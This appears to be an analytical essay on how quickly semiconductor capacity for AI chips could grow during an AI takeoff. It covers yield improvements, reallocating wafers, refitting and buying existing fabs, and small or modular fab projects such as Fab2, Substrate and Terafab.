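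AI might shorten fab projects more by developing processes that are easier to build fabs for. Chipmakers now choose a process mainly for the performance and cost of its chips. If speed of expansion mattered more, an AI could look for a process with fewer steps, fewer EUV exposures or less sensitive tools. A process with a quarter fewer steps would need fewer tools for the same output and would probably have a shorter wafer cycle time. Nobody knows how much performance such a process would give up, and fab projects would benefit only after the AI had developed it.

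### More computing power from existing fabs

A better process can also raise the supply of computing power without any new fab. The simplest way is to improve the yield. The table uses the textbook formula again, for a large AI processor of eight square centimetres:

| Fatal defects per square centimetre | Yield | Working chips, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 1.5 |
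| 0.02 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.2 |

Halving the defects in the first row would raise output as much as expanding the fab by half. At the pace assumed earlier for the ramp, this would take three learning cycles, or about six months. In a mature process, the remaining defects are usually harder to remove. The real gain would also be smaller because chipmakers already sell many partly faulty processors with the faulty sections switched off.

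Chipmakers also improve the transistors in fabs that are already running. For example, TSMC says that N3P, a refined version of its 3-nanometre technology, makes chips about 5 percent faster than the previous version at the same leakage, or reduces their power use by 5 to 10 percent at the same speed. AI might find more improvements of this kind, and each would apply to every new wafer once the chipmaker had qualified it.

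Halving the defects and making the chips 5 percent faster would together raise a fab's output of computing power by about 56 percent. Better chip designs could raise it further without changing the process. But yield can't exceed 100 percent, and successive refinements to the same transistor tend to bring smaller gains. Larger gains usually require a new transistor structure or material, and the chipmaker has to install new tools to produce it.

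## Refitting existing fabs instead of building new ones

Higher yields and better transistors get more computing power from the wafers that already go to AI chips. Chipmakers can also use a larger share of their wafers for AI chips or refit old plants for newer processes. The table lists these routes by how much of the old plant they reuse. Its times are rough estimates for today's builders.

| Route | What it skips | What remains | Time to extra AI chips |
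|---|---|---|---|
| Switching wafers from phones to AI chips | Building, tools, process qualification | Wafer cycle, packaging, memory | About 6 months |
| Removing bottlenecks on a line | Building, most tools | Faster or extra tools for the slowest steps | Months, or up to 2 years if the line needs EUV machines |
| Converting a line to a newer node | Permits, building, some tools | New tools, qualification, ramp | 1–2 years |
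| Fitting out an empty shell | Most permits and construction | All tools, qualification, ramp | 1–2 years |
| Extending a site | Search for land, some permits and utilities | Construction and everything after it | 2–3 years |

### Switching wafers from phones to AI chips

A 3-nanometre fab can switch from phone processors to AI processors by changing the masks, if the AI chip already has a design for that process. The wafers then spend 14 to 20 weeks in the fab. Epoch AI assumes about ten more weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the AI chip, mostly for packaging and testing. The whole switch therefore takes about half a year.

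TSMC is already shifting its 3-nanometre output towards AI. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60 percent of that output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, including the general-purpose processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. Phone chips account for 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or roughly two gigawatts' worth, using Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres per gigawatt.

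AI companies can easily outbid phone makers for these wafers. Epoch AI estimates that processor silicon makes up only 13 to 14 percent of spending on AI chip components, so doubling the price of a wafer would raise that spending by about 14 percent. But TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. In July 2026, TSMC's Wei told analysts that he wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because customers couldn't survive it.

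Phone makers may give up some wafers anyway, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing demand. Others are moving to the 2-nanometre process, where they will soon compete with AI chips for capacity again. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple, which once took nearly all of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, will take less than half of its 2-nanometre output.

Memory and packaging are harder to reallocate. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging in 2025, leaving little to take from other users. Memory makers can switch lines from ordinary DRAM, but high-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as many wafers per bit. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25 percent fall in consumer device sales would free DRAM equal, in bits, to almost 80 percent of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory. If the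 same wafers were used for high-bandwidth memory, they would meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand.

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing, but in July Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. TSMC has refitted a display factory it bought from Innolux to help fill the gap. A display factory is suitable because packaging patterns are coarse. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that the plant will exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would be around 40 percent of TSMC's total, if analysts' estimates of 90,000 to 110,000 are right.

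### Removing bottlenecks on a line

A line can finish wafers only as fast as its slowest group of tools. Suppose the lithography tools can handle 25,000 wafers a month, the etching tools 27,000 and the measuring tools 30,000. Speeding up lithography by 20 percent raises output by only 8 percent, because etching then becomes the limit. The chipmaker has to improve several groups in turn, and each improvement costs more as the other groups run out of spare capacity.

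TSMC is also sending some layers of its 3-nanometre wafers to other fabs. If the busiest tools in the 3-nanometre fab had one in ten fewer layers to process per wafer, they could handle 11 percent more wafers. This works best for the coarse upper wiring, which older tools can make. Sending layers out doesn't raise the output of a fab limited by EUV lithography unless the other fab has spare EUV machines. Moving wafers between fabs also lengthens the cycle time and raises the risk of contamination.

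Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above 100 percent of their official capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because official capacity allows for time lost to maintenance and breakdowns, and a well-run line can sometimes lose less time than that. But a line this full would probably take longer to finish each wafer, according to FabTime's formula.

TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, an increase of 23 to 35 percent, according to a press report relayed by TrendForce. None of TSMC's announced new 3-nanometre fabs will open before 2027, so the extra wafers must have come from existing buildings. The report doesn't show how much of the gain came from using old tools better and how much from installing or converting tools. The gain was unusual for a three-year-old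 process, because Wei says TSMC has historically stopped adding capacity once a node reaches its target, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

### Converting a line to a newer node

TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and making capacity more flexible across its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes. Neighbouring nodes share many tools, so TSMC can keep some and replace or upgrade the rest. It then has to qualify the new process on the mixture of old and new tools. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes two years, most of it spent waiting for new tools, so a conversion that reuses more tools could be faster.

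TSMC has a lot of older capacity that could be converted. In the third quarter of 2026, its 5-nanometre process brought in 28 percent of wafer revenue and its 7-nanometre process 10 percent, compared with 33 percent for 3 nanometres, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). But much of the 5-nanometre capacity already makes AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and converting a line reduces output.

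Suppose a 5-nanometre line makes 25,000 AI wafers a month. The chipmaker converts it to a newer process by taking a quarter of each kind of tool out of service for four months at a time. The conversion takes 16 months, during which the line makes 100,000 fewer wafers than it otherwise would. The newer process has more steps, so the converted line makes only 20,000 wafers a month, but each provides 1.5 times as much computing power. Its monthly output is therefore equivalent to 30,000 old wafers, 5,000 more than before, and the chipmaker needs another 20 months to recover the lost output.

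The quarters of the fab converted first recover about 30,000 of the lost wafers while the work continues. Recovering the remaining 70,000 takes another 14 months, so the chipmaker breaks even two and a half years after starting. In a short takeoff, such a conversion would reduce the supply of computing power when people wanted it most. If the old line made phone chips, however, the AI industry loses nothing during the conversion and gains as soon as the first quarter of the fab is converted. AI could also improve the result by planning shorter shutdowns or finding ways to keep more of the old tools.

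### Whether the building can take the new tools

Fabs that already use EUV lithography are the easiest to convert, because their builders designed them for the heaviest tools. Many older fabs use only DUV machines, and adding EUV can strain the building in several ways:

- **Floor loading.** An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes. A floor designed for lighter tools may need extra columns or a separate foundation under each machine, and the route from the loading dock has to bear the weight too.
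- **Ceiling height.** Crews need cranes above the machine to lift out heavy parts, and the rails that carry wafers between tools also run overhead. Raising a cleanroom ceiling means moving the fans, filters and ducts above it.
- **Vibration.** Even a floor strong enough to hold a machine may shake too much for it to print accurately.
- **Power and cooling.** Each machine needs more than a megawatt, so ten need more than 10 megawatts, and the building has to get rid of nearly all of that as heat. The machines also need hydrogen, which requires its own pipes and safety systems.

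Vibration is the least obvious of these problems. In the simplest model, a floor with stiffness k that carries a mass m vibrates most readily at the frequency

f = (1/2π) × √(k/m)

If heavier tools double the combined mass of the floor and equipment, the floor's natural frequency falls by 29 percent. That can bring it closer to the slow vibrations from footsteps, pumps and traffic. Doubling the floor's stiffness restores the original frequency, but this usually means working on the structure underneath a cleanroom.

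AI could survey an old building and find the cheapest changes, and robots could do the work around the clock. The robots would still have to keep dust and vibration away from any tools left running nearby, and new concrete would still need time to harden. If these constraints slow the refit enough, it is quicker to empty the building completely or to build another.

### Empty shells and bought fabs

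Chipmakers can skip most of the construction if they have or can buy an empty building. Micron (2026), one of the three largest memory makers, announced in January that it had signed a letter of intent to buy a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker PSMC for $1.8 billion. The fab has 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, about 70 percent as much as Exyte's typical large fab. Micron completed the purchase by mid-March, as Chowdhry reports in *Micron Technology To Expand DRAM Capacity With Second Fab Plan* (2026).

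PSMC is still moving out of the building gradually while Micron installs its own tools in phases, and Manufacturing Dive reports that Micron expects meaningful output from the second half of 2027. That is about 16 to 21 months after the purchase. Particle.news' *Micron Closes Purchase of PSMC's Tongluo P5 Fab* gives the target as shipments in Micron's fiscal 2028, which begins around September 2027.

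Micron broke ground on a new fab inside an existing complex in Singapore in January 2026 and expects its first wafers in the second half of 2028. That is 30 to 35 months, about 14 months longer than at Tongluo. The comparison is imperfect because the Singapore fab will make a different kind of memory and have more than twice the cleanroom space. But the 14-month difference is close to the 16 months that Exyte gives for construction in Singapore, which suggests that buying a building saves the construction time and little else.

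If TSMC already had an empty shell, it would need only its usual year to go from the first tools to volume production. If the tools were also ready, the lead time would fall from 31 months in Taiwan and 50 months in the United States to about 12 months in both.

Chipmakers could prepare for a surge in demand by keeping spare shells. A $5 billion building costs $250 million a year in interest at 5 percent, plus upkeep. If delay costs $5 million a day, skipping the 19 months that permits and construction take in Taiwan is worth $2.9 billion, or more than 11 years of interest. Spare shells could pay off even if the surge was years away. But the owner would have to guess what tools the building would need to hold, and an old shell could have the same problems as an old fab.

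Few spare shells exist today. Chiam and colleagues say that a lack of cleanroom space will prevent TSMC from adding enough capacity to meet demand before 2028. In a sudden takeoff, chipmakers could buy up fabs that make older chips, as Micron did. But that would displace production of chips used in cars and machinery, and a growing robot industry would need those chips too.

Extending an existing site ranks last because it reuses only the land, the utilities and the nearby workforce. Micron's planned second fab at Tongluo is an example. Extending a site mostly saves preparation time, so even an extension that needed no new permits would take about 25 months from the start of construction to volume production on the Taiwanese schedule. The site's supply of land, power and water is also limited.

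### How far reallocation can go

If AI already uses a share s of some resource, giving AI all of it multiplies AI's supply by at most 1/s, or log₂(1/s) doublings. The four companies in Epoch AI's study used about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Reallocation alone could therefore have raised AI chip output up to 8.3-fold, or about three doublings. Leaving a fifth of the wafers for other uses would have reduced this to 6.7-fold, or 2.7 doublings.

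AI companies have since used up much of that room. If TSMC makes about two million 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 60 percent go to AI, AI will use 1.2 million of them. It will use another 0.4 million 5-nanometre wafers if its use of that process stays near the 2025 level. The total would be 1.6 million out of roughly 4.4 million wafers, or 36 percent. This estimate includes some networking chips and general-purpose processors that the 12 percent figure leaves out, so the real increase in AI's share is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

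| Resource | AI's share | Maximum increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 times | 3.1 |
| 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, 2026 (rough estimate) | 36% | 2.8 times | 1.5 |
| 3-nanometre wafers only, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2 times | 0.2 |
| DRAM wafers, 2026 | 22–28% | 3.6–4.5 times | 1.9–2.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory and CoWoS, 2025 | Over 90% | Under 1.1 times | Under 0.2 |

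The DRAM row is derived from Chiam and colleagues' figures, in which high-bandwidth memory accounts for about 9 percent of all DRAM bits but needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM. The row overstates what is possible, because AI servers also need ordinary DRAM.

### Why AI computing power can outgrow the fabs

The supply of new AI computing power depends on three things:

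computing power = total wafers × AI's share × computing power per wafer

Only the first requires more fab capacity. AI chip production has recently grown faster than total leading-edge output. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers rose 2.3-fold, from 466,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 1.09 million in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, quarterly sales of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of it for AI chips, rose 4.5-fold, from $2.5 billion to $11.2 billion. Higher prices may explain part of that increase, but TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity also grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

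This can't continue once AI has most of the wafers. Suppose that total capacity grows by 25 percent a year, close to Davidson's rate, and that AI's share starts at 12 percent and doubles every year until it runs out of room:

| Year | Total wafers | AI's share | AI wafers, relative to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 24% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 48% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 96% | 15.6 |
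| 4 | 2.44 | 100% | 20.3 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 100% | 25.4 |

The supply of AI wafers grows by 150 percent a year for three years, while total capacity less than doubles. Growth in AI wafer supply then falls to about 30 percent and settles at 25 percent. Extrapolating from the first three years would give almost 100 times the original supply in year 5, about four times too much. Better chips would raise the computing power from each wafer throughout, but they wouldn't prevent the slowdown.

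How much refitting can add therefore depends on when a takeoff happens. If superhuman AI had arrived in 2025, its owners could in principle have gained three doublings from existing logic fabs while they waited for new ones, although memory and packaging would have held them back. By a rough estimate, about one and a half doublings remain in 2026. If the AI industry uses most of those before superhuman AI arrives, further growth in the number of AI chips will depend on new capacity almost from the start.

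## Small, modular and single-building fabs

Chipmakers usually add capacity by building another very large and expensive plant. Several companies want to build fabs that are much smaller, arrive in prefabricated pieces or combine work that normally happens at separate sites. The table lists the best-known projects and what each had achieved as of its latest reports, which run to December 2026. None has yet made leading-edge chips in volume, and only half aim to do so.

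| Project | Intended chips | Promised speed | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Fab (Japan) | Sensors and simple circuits | Chips in a few days | Tools on sale, working prototype circuits |
| Cubefab (United States) | Power switches | A fab in under a year | Designs, but no known working fab |
| Fab2, formerly Atomic Semi (United States) | Prototypes | Chips in hours or days | A laboratory, with a warehouse under conversion |
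| Rapidus (Japan) | 2-nanometre processors | Wafers in 50 days | A pilot line with working transistors |
| Substrate (United States) | Leading-edge processors | None published | Printed test patterns |
| Terafab (United States) | AI processors and memory | Volume production by the third quarter of 2028 | Early work on the site |

### Why fabs are large

A chipmaker can't buy a third of a tool, and different kinds of tool work at different speeds. Suppose that a lithography tool can handle 6,000 wafers a month, an etching tool 8,000 and an ion implanter, which shoots atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties, 20,000. The number of tools a fab needs then depends on its size as follows:

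| Wafers a month | Lithography | Etching | Implanters | Tools per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 24,000 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 120,000 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 0.34 |

The smallest fab needs almost 50 percent more tools per wafer than the largest, because its implanter stands idle 70 percent of the time. Most of the reduction in tools per wafer comes before a fab reaches 24,000 wafers a month. Omiya, a former director of the Japanese chip research company SELETE, put the threshold at 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in the early 2000s. Below that, he wrote, a fab leaves some of the capacity of its fastest tools unused.

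Slower tools would solve this problem if they were cheap enough. Omiya calculated that a fab making 5,000 wafers a month could match the costs of one making 20,000 if its tools ran at a quarter of the speed and cost a quarter as much. Toolmakers and chipmakers in Japan hoped to have such tools on the market by 2005. But David Lam, the founder of Lam Research, had already pointed out in Semiconductor Digest's *Minifabs lower barriers to 300mm* (1999) that halving a tool's speed doesn't halve its price, because some parts require a minimum amount of space and money however few wafers the tool processes. If a quarter-speed tool costs half as much as a full-speed one, the fab pays twice as much for tools per wafer.

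Water treatment, gas supply and power equipment also cost less per wafer at larger scale. A common engineering rule of thumb is that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By this rule, a water plant a quarter of the size would cost 44 percent as much (0.25^0.6), or about 1.7 times as much per wafer.

Large fabs also lose a smaller share of their capacity when a tool breaks down. If one of ten identical tools fails, the fab loses a tenth of its capacity at that step. In a fab with only one tool of that kind, every wafer has to wait for the repair.

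An AI company in a hurry could probably afford the extra cost, because processor wafers are a small part of what it spends on chips. Wasting scarce tools is a bigger problem. With 20 EUV layers per wafer, one EUV machine can handle about 2,450 wafers a month. A fab making 3,000 a month would need two machines and leave almost 40 percent of their capacity unused, while other fabs waited for machines from ASML.

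### What a smaller fab could gain

A smaller fab needs less concrete, piping and labour, but it may not be much faster to build, because builders of very large fabs do the extra work in parallel. A small fab's tools still need time to settle, and its first wafers still take time to come out.

The larger gain would come from building the same small fab many times. Workers in a factory could assemble and test standard sections while other crews prepared the site, and they would learn from each copy how to make the next one faster. An owner could also start using the first section while adding others. TSMC already gets some of this benefit by building its large fabs in phases.

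Small fabs might also put new processes to use earlier. Lam recalled that his company's first etching tool gave good, repeatable results in the early 1980s, but raising its speed delayed its commercial release significantly. A fab that needed only a few wafers an hour could have used the slow version. If AI invented a better process, a small fab could start making chips with it while toolmakers were still working on speed. The few chips it made could be valuable for testing the process and the designs.

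### Half-inch wafers and fabs in containers

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) took miniaturisation furthest with the Minimal Fab, which uses wafers 12.5 millimetres across and tools of a standard size. A sealed shuttle carries each wafer between the tools and keeps dust off it, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. Instead of using masks, the system projects patterns from a computer file with an array of tiny movable mirrors, so engineers can change a pattern without waiting for a new mask.

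The supplier says in Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* that a Minimal Fab can finish chips in a few days, whereas making the masks alone can take months for a large fab. In March 2021 Yokogawa completed a prototype circuit for Japan's space agency, and all of its roughly 1,000 transistors worked, which is good evidence that the system can make simple chips. But a current AI processor has more than 100 billion transistors, and projection with mirrors typically prints features about a micrometre wide, far too coarse for a leading-edge chip. A large AI processor also wouldn't fit on a half-inch wafer, because it needs about eight square centimetres and the wafer has only 1.2.

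AIST's *Minimal Fab* gives manufacturing costs of between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual amount. This comparison is for small batches and trials, for which a large fab is very expensive. It doesn't mean that a Minimal Fab could make millions of chips more cheaply.

The American start-up InchFab uses larger wafers, about four inches across, in fabs roughly the size of shipping containers. TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* gives a price of $5 million to $15 million. Founder Mitchell Hsing, talking about specialised industrial and aerospace chips, argues that keeping a fab busy matters more to its costs than wafer size, and says InchFab can often match the prices of fabs that use eight-inch wafers. He acknowledges that lithography is the company's main limitation, because it determines how small the features can be and how fast the fab can work.

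### How many small fabs equal a large one

TSMC's largest fabs can each make more than 100,000 wafers a month, and cost up to $10 billion in 2020, according to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020). The number of small fabs needed to process the same area of silicon is

number of small fabs = (100,000 / wafers a month in the small fab) × (300 / wafer diameter in millimetres)²

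A wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter, so one 300-millimetre wafer has as much area as four 150-millimetre wafers, or 576 of the Minimal Fab's. The next table uses Omiya's small fab, assuming 300-millimetre wafers, and a small sensor fab that Aalto University uses as a teaching example. The Minimal Fab's speed is a generous guess of one finished wafer a minute, day and night.

| Small fab | Wafers a month | Wafer diameter | Fabs needed to match the large one |
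|---|---|---|---|
| Omiya's small fab | 5,000 | 300 mm | 20 |
| Sensor fab | 1,500 | 150 mm | 267 |
| Minimal Fab (assumed speed) | 43,200 | 12.5 mm | 1,333 |

Either set of small fabs appears to cost less than the $10 billion large fab. The sensor fab costs €20 million, so 267 of them would cost €5.3 billion. At SemiMedia's starting price of $5.8 million, 1,333 Minimal Fabs would cost $7.7 billion.

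But the same wafer area can require different amounts of processing. A wafer of AI processors might need 80 mask layers, and a wafer of simple sensors perhaps ten. If the sensor fab had to process eight times as many layers per wafer, its output would fall to an eighth. Matching the large fab would then take about 2,100 sensor fabs, which would cost €43 billion and still couldn't print the fine layers. If the Minimal Fab finished a wafer every ten minutes instead of every minute, the number of Minimal Fabs needed would rise to 13,000 and their cost to $77 billion.

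### Prefabricated fabs

The New York company Nanotronics designed Cubefab around prefabricated sections. Architizer describes a central building of 8,500 square feet for services and administration, with one to four fab wings of 19,000 square feet each. The owner can start with one wing and add more as demand grows. Nanotronics plans to supply the prefabricated components and says a fab could be built in less than a year. AI would monitor the sensors and adjust the process while the fab was running.

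That build time is not comparable with the 31 months for a leading-edge fab in Taiwan. Cubefab is meant for devices that switch electric power, which are made from materials such as gallium oxide and don't need the very fine patterns of a processor. Nanotronics doesn't expect to make computer processors or graphics chips soon, according to 3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs*, a repost of a 2024 Tom's Hardware article. Even with all four wings, the facility would cover less than 100,000 square feet, while the cleanroom alone in Exyte's typical large fab is more than four times that size.

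Nanotronics has been promoting the idea for years. Three press accounts rely on founder Matthew Putman's description of his own plans: Fast Company's from October 2023, as recorded in Slashdot's *Startup Aims to Build Hundreds of Chip Factories with Prefab Parts*; the Tom's Hardware article, which drew on a Wall Street Journal interview; and Varanasi's (2025) Business Insider report, *The CEO building the 'Ikea of factories' wants to democratize semiconductor production*. In April 2026 the CubeFabs website still listed no operating Cubefab, so the claim that one can be built in under a year is untested.

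### A factory that makes fabs

Fab2 comes closest to the idea of a self-expanding chip industry, because it wants to mass-produce fabs. Chip architect Jim Keller and Sam Zeloof, who made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, founded the company as Atomic Semi in 2022. Tom's Hardware reports in *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* that the company designs and builds all its own tools, including pumps, valves, vacuum chambers and lithography machines. This would make it much less dependent on the usual toolmakers.

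The drawback is low throughput. Fab2's lithography tool draws the pattern with an electron beam, so it needs no mask and an engineer could have a prototype within hours or days. But MForum's *Fab2 – фаб фабов* (2026) explains that drawing one layer of even a small chip can take much longer than an EUV machine takes to expose a whole wafer. ASML's current standard EUV machine is rated at about 16 seconds per wafer, and each wafer has room for about 640 chips of one square centimetre. Even if an electron beam could draw a layer of one such chip in 16 seconds, matching the EUV machine would take about 640 beams. Mass-producing the tools could help, but Fab2 would need an enormous number of them.

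Fab2 has also claimed much larger facilities than journalists could confirm. In April 2026 Zeloof said the company was moving into a 120,000-square-foot headquarters and fab in Austin. Sun Media's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部* (2026) reports that the Austin American-Statesman found only plans to convert about 13,500 square feet of a warehouse into offices and research space, for $3.9 million. Fab2 also claimed a 30,000-square-foot manufacturing site in nearby Lockhart, but the head of the town's economic development agency said the company had no plant there. Some of these plans may still go ahead, but there is little evidence so far that Fab2 can make fabs in quantity.

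### Rapidus and the value of faster wafers

Rapidus is the only one of these newcomers known to have made transistors of the leading-edge type. Its fab is a full-size plant with EUV machines. If single-wafer processing shortens cycle time as much as Rapidus promises, engineers will save 70 days per learning cycle, or 14 months over six cycles.

The company's overall schedule is less remarkable. Rapidus started building in Hokkaido in September 2023 and has aimed for volume production in 2027, at least 40 months later. An experienced builder in Taiwan takes about 25 months from the start of construction. Rapidus had to hire and train its workforce and learn a process based on IBM's research, so the comparison shows that a new chipmaker can lose more time learning the business than a faster line saves. It isn't evidence that single-wafer processing is slow.

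### Substrate's X-ray machine

The American start-up Substrate wants to replace EUV machines with X-ray lithography, which can in principle print finer patterns because X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. Its machine contains a small particle accelerator that brings electrons close to the speed of light. A row of magnets then bends the electrons' path back and forth, which makes them give off intense X-rays.

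According to 莊 in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, Substrate says it has printed 12-nanometre features whose size varies by only about 0.25 nanometres across a wafer, and that every layer would need just one exposure. The company puts the cost of its lithography tool at $50 million, compared with about $400 million for an EUV machine. If a medium-sized fab could replace ten EUV machines one for one, it would save $3.5 billion. Cheaper lithography would also make smaller fabs more economical, and a new supplier could relieve the shortage of EUV machines.

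The saving depends on how many wafers the tool can expose an hour, and Substrate has kept most technical details secret. The company would need new masks, optics and light-sensitive coatings, since those made for EUV don't work with X-rays. Stray X-rays could pass through the coating and damage the transistors underneath. Substrate plans to run its own fabs in the United States instead of selling its machine, so it would have to learn all the other steps of chipmaking. Experts expect it to need at least another five years, until 2031 or later. EUV took more than ten years to get from laboratory tests to volume production.

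### Terafab's plan

Terafab, Elon Musk's project with Tesla and SpaceX, is the most ambitious attempt to change how a fab is organised. When Musk announced it in March 2026, he wanted to make masks, logic chips and memory chips in one building in Austin, and to package and test the chips there too. Engineers could make a chip, test it, correct the mask and try again without sending anything to another site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports his claim that no other facility in the world can do all this.

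How much time this saves depends on what engineers are waiting for. Suppose one round of design takes 154 days: 14 to make masks, 100 to process wafers, 30 for packaging and testing, and 10 for shipping and handovers. Eliminating the shipping and handovers saves 6 percent. Halving the wafer processing time saves 32 percent, but any fab can do that for a few priority lots. Musk's companies would gain control over whose wafers get priority, which they don't have at TSMC, but they wouldn't need the memory fab next door for that.

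Sharing a site could also cause problems. Memory and logic use different processes, so engineers have to bring each to a good yield separately. A fault in a shared gas or water supply might stop production of both.

The plan has since changed. In August SpaceX and Tesla chose Grimes County, northwest of Houston, for the main complex, with a first phase costing $16.8 billion. Tom's Hardware expects the complex to use Intel's 14A process (*Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*). The companies eventually want more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, over 200 times the cleanroom area of Exyte's typical fab. Tesla is building a research centre near Austin, where it plans to make the first test chip, so at least some of the early design work will happen away from the volume production site.

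### What Terafab had built by December 2026

Reports of the start of construction differ by almost four months:

| Date in 2026 | Report |
|---|---|
| 13 August | A local radio station announces that Musk has broken ground |
| November | A construction data company lists Terafab among projects started in October |
| 30 November | A Russian technology site describes new buildings going up |
| 3 December | Permits are still under county review, and the planned construction period has just begun |

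The radio report is KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026). According to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), the October date comes from Dodge Construction Network, which ranked Terafab as the largest non-residential project started in the United States that month. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) bases its account of new buildings on photographs of the site.

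*SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) is the most detailed local account. Despite its headline, it describes permits under review and an application for a concrete plant, with construction planned from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028. If the project was still waiting for permits and a concrete plant in December, work on the fab itself had probably not got far, though crews may well have been clearing the land and putting up temporary buildings since the summer.

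### Can Terafab meet its target?

On 20 October Musk said he was aiming for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). The test chip, a simple memory circuit, is due in Austin in May or June 2027.

Counting from 1 December 2026, the target leaves 19 to 22 months to build the fab, install the tools and qualify the process. Typical schedules would give later dates:

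| Schedule | Months from start of construction | Volume production at Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 19–22 | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Taiwan | 25 | January 2029 |
| United States | 36 | December 2029 |

Musk would have to beat the usual time in Taiwan by three to six months with a company that has never built a fab. Opening a small section first would make this easier, and the plan is consistent with that, since construction continues after the target date. In that case, the number of wafers would matter as much as the date, because a few hundred a month from one section would be weak evidence of how fast anyone can build a large fab.

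Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is a similar project, with a budget of $17 billion, almost the same as Terafab's first phase. In August 2026 Sun Media reported that Samsung expected to make the first chips there by the end of the year, about five years after it announced the project. The project has taken this long partly because Samsung was short of customers, which shouldn't be a problem for Terafab.

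Analysts doubt that Terafab can get the tools and know-how in time. Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon expects a newcomer to wait a couple of years for an EUV machine. If Terafab had ordered its machines when Musk announced the project in March 2026, they would arrive around March 2028. That would leave three to six months before the target for work that usually takes TSMC about a year. Intel might be able to help by giving up some of its own machines or its place in ASML's queue.

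Know-how may take even longer to acquire. The veteran analyst's estimate of five to ten years for a project like this would put volume production between 2031 and 2036. When Musk announced Terafab, some readers of Tom's Hardware asked who would license a leading-edge process to him. Intel's involvement partly answers that question, but Intel hasn't yet used its new 14A process in volume production, so Terafab can't copy a mature fab. Musk has denied rumours that TSMC would take over the plant, and insists that his companies will build and run it themselves. According to Origo, he hasn't ruled out renting part of it to TSMC. TSMC's experience could get that part working sooner.

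Musk's long-term goal is for Terafab to supply a terawatt of computing power a year, about 50 times his estimate of what the world produces now. That would take 3,500 EUV machines, by Patel's figure of three and a half for each gigawatt a year, and ASML would need 54 years to make them at its 2026 rate. Even if the first phase opened on time, Musk would still need a huge expansion of toolmaking, or a replacement for EUV, to reach a terawatt a year.

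## Where chip engineers and takeoff modellers disagree

Fab engineers and AI takeoff modellers disagree about what superhuman AI could do, much as Musk and his critics disagree about what a determined company can do with human workers. Some modellers expect chip output to double at least once a year once AI and robots do all the work, while several people in the industry expect it to grow not much faster than it does today. Much of the gap arises because the two groups assume different kinds of AI and forecast different quantities over different periods.

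### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who has spent more than three years building AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States has made one of the most detailed cases that AI would do little to speed up growth in chip production. The industry association SEMI projects that leading-edge capacity (7 nanometres and below) will grow by 14 percent a year. The engineer thinks AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise this to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent, even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time.

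| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Capacity after 3 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI's projection | 14% | 5.3 years | 1.48 |
| With AI and robots, low estimate | 16.8% | 4.5 years | 1.59 |
| With AI and robots, high estimate | 18.2% | 4.1 years | 1.65 |

After three years, the world would have only 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without the AI.

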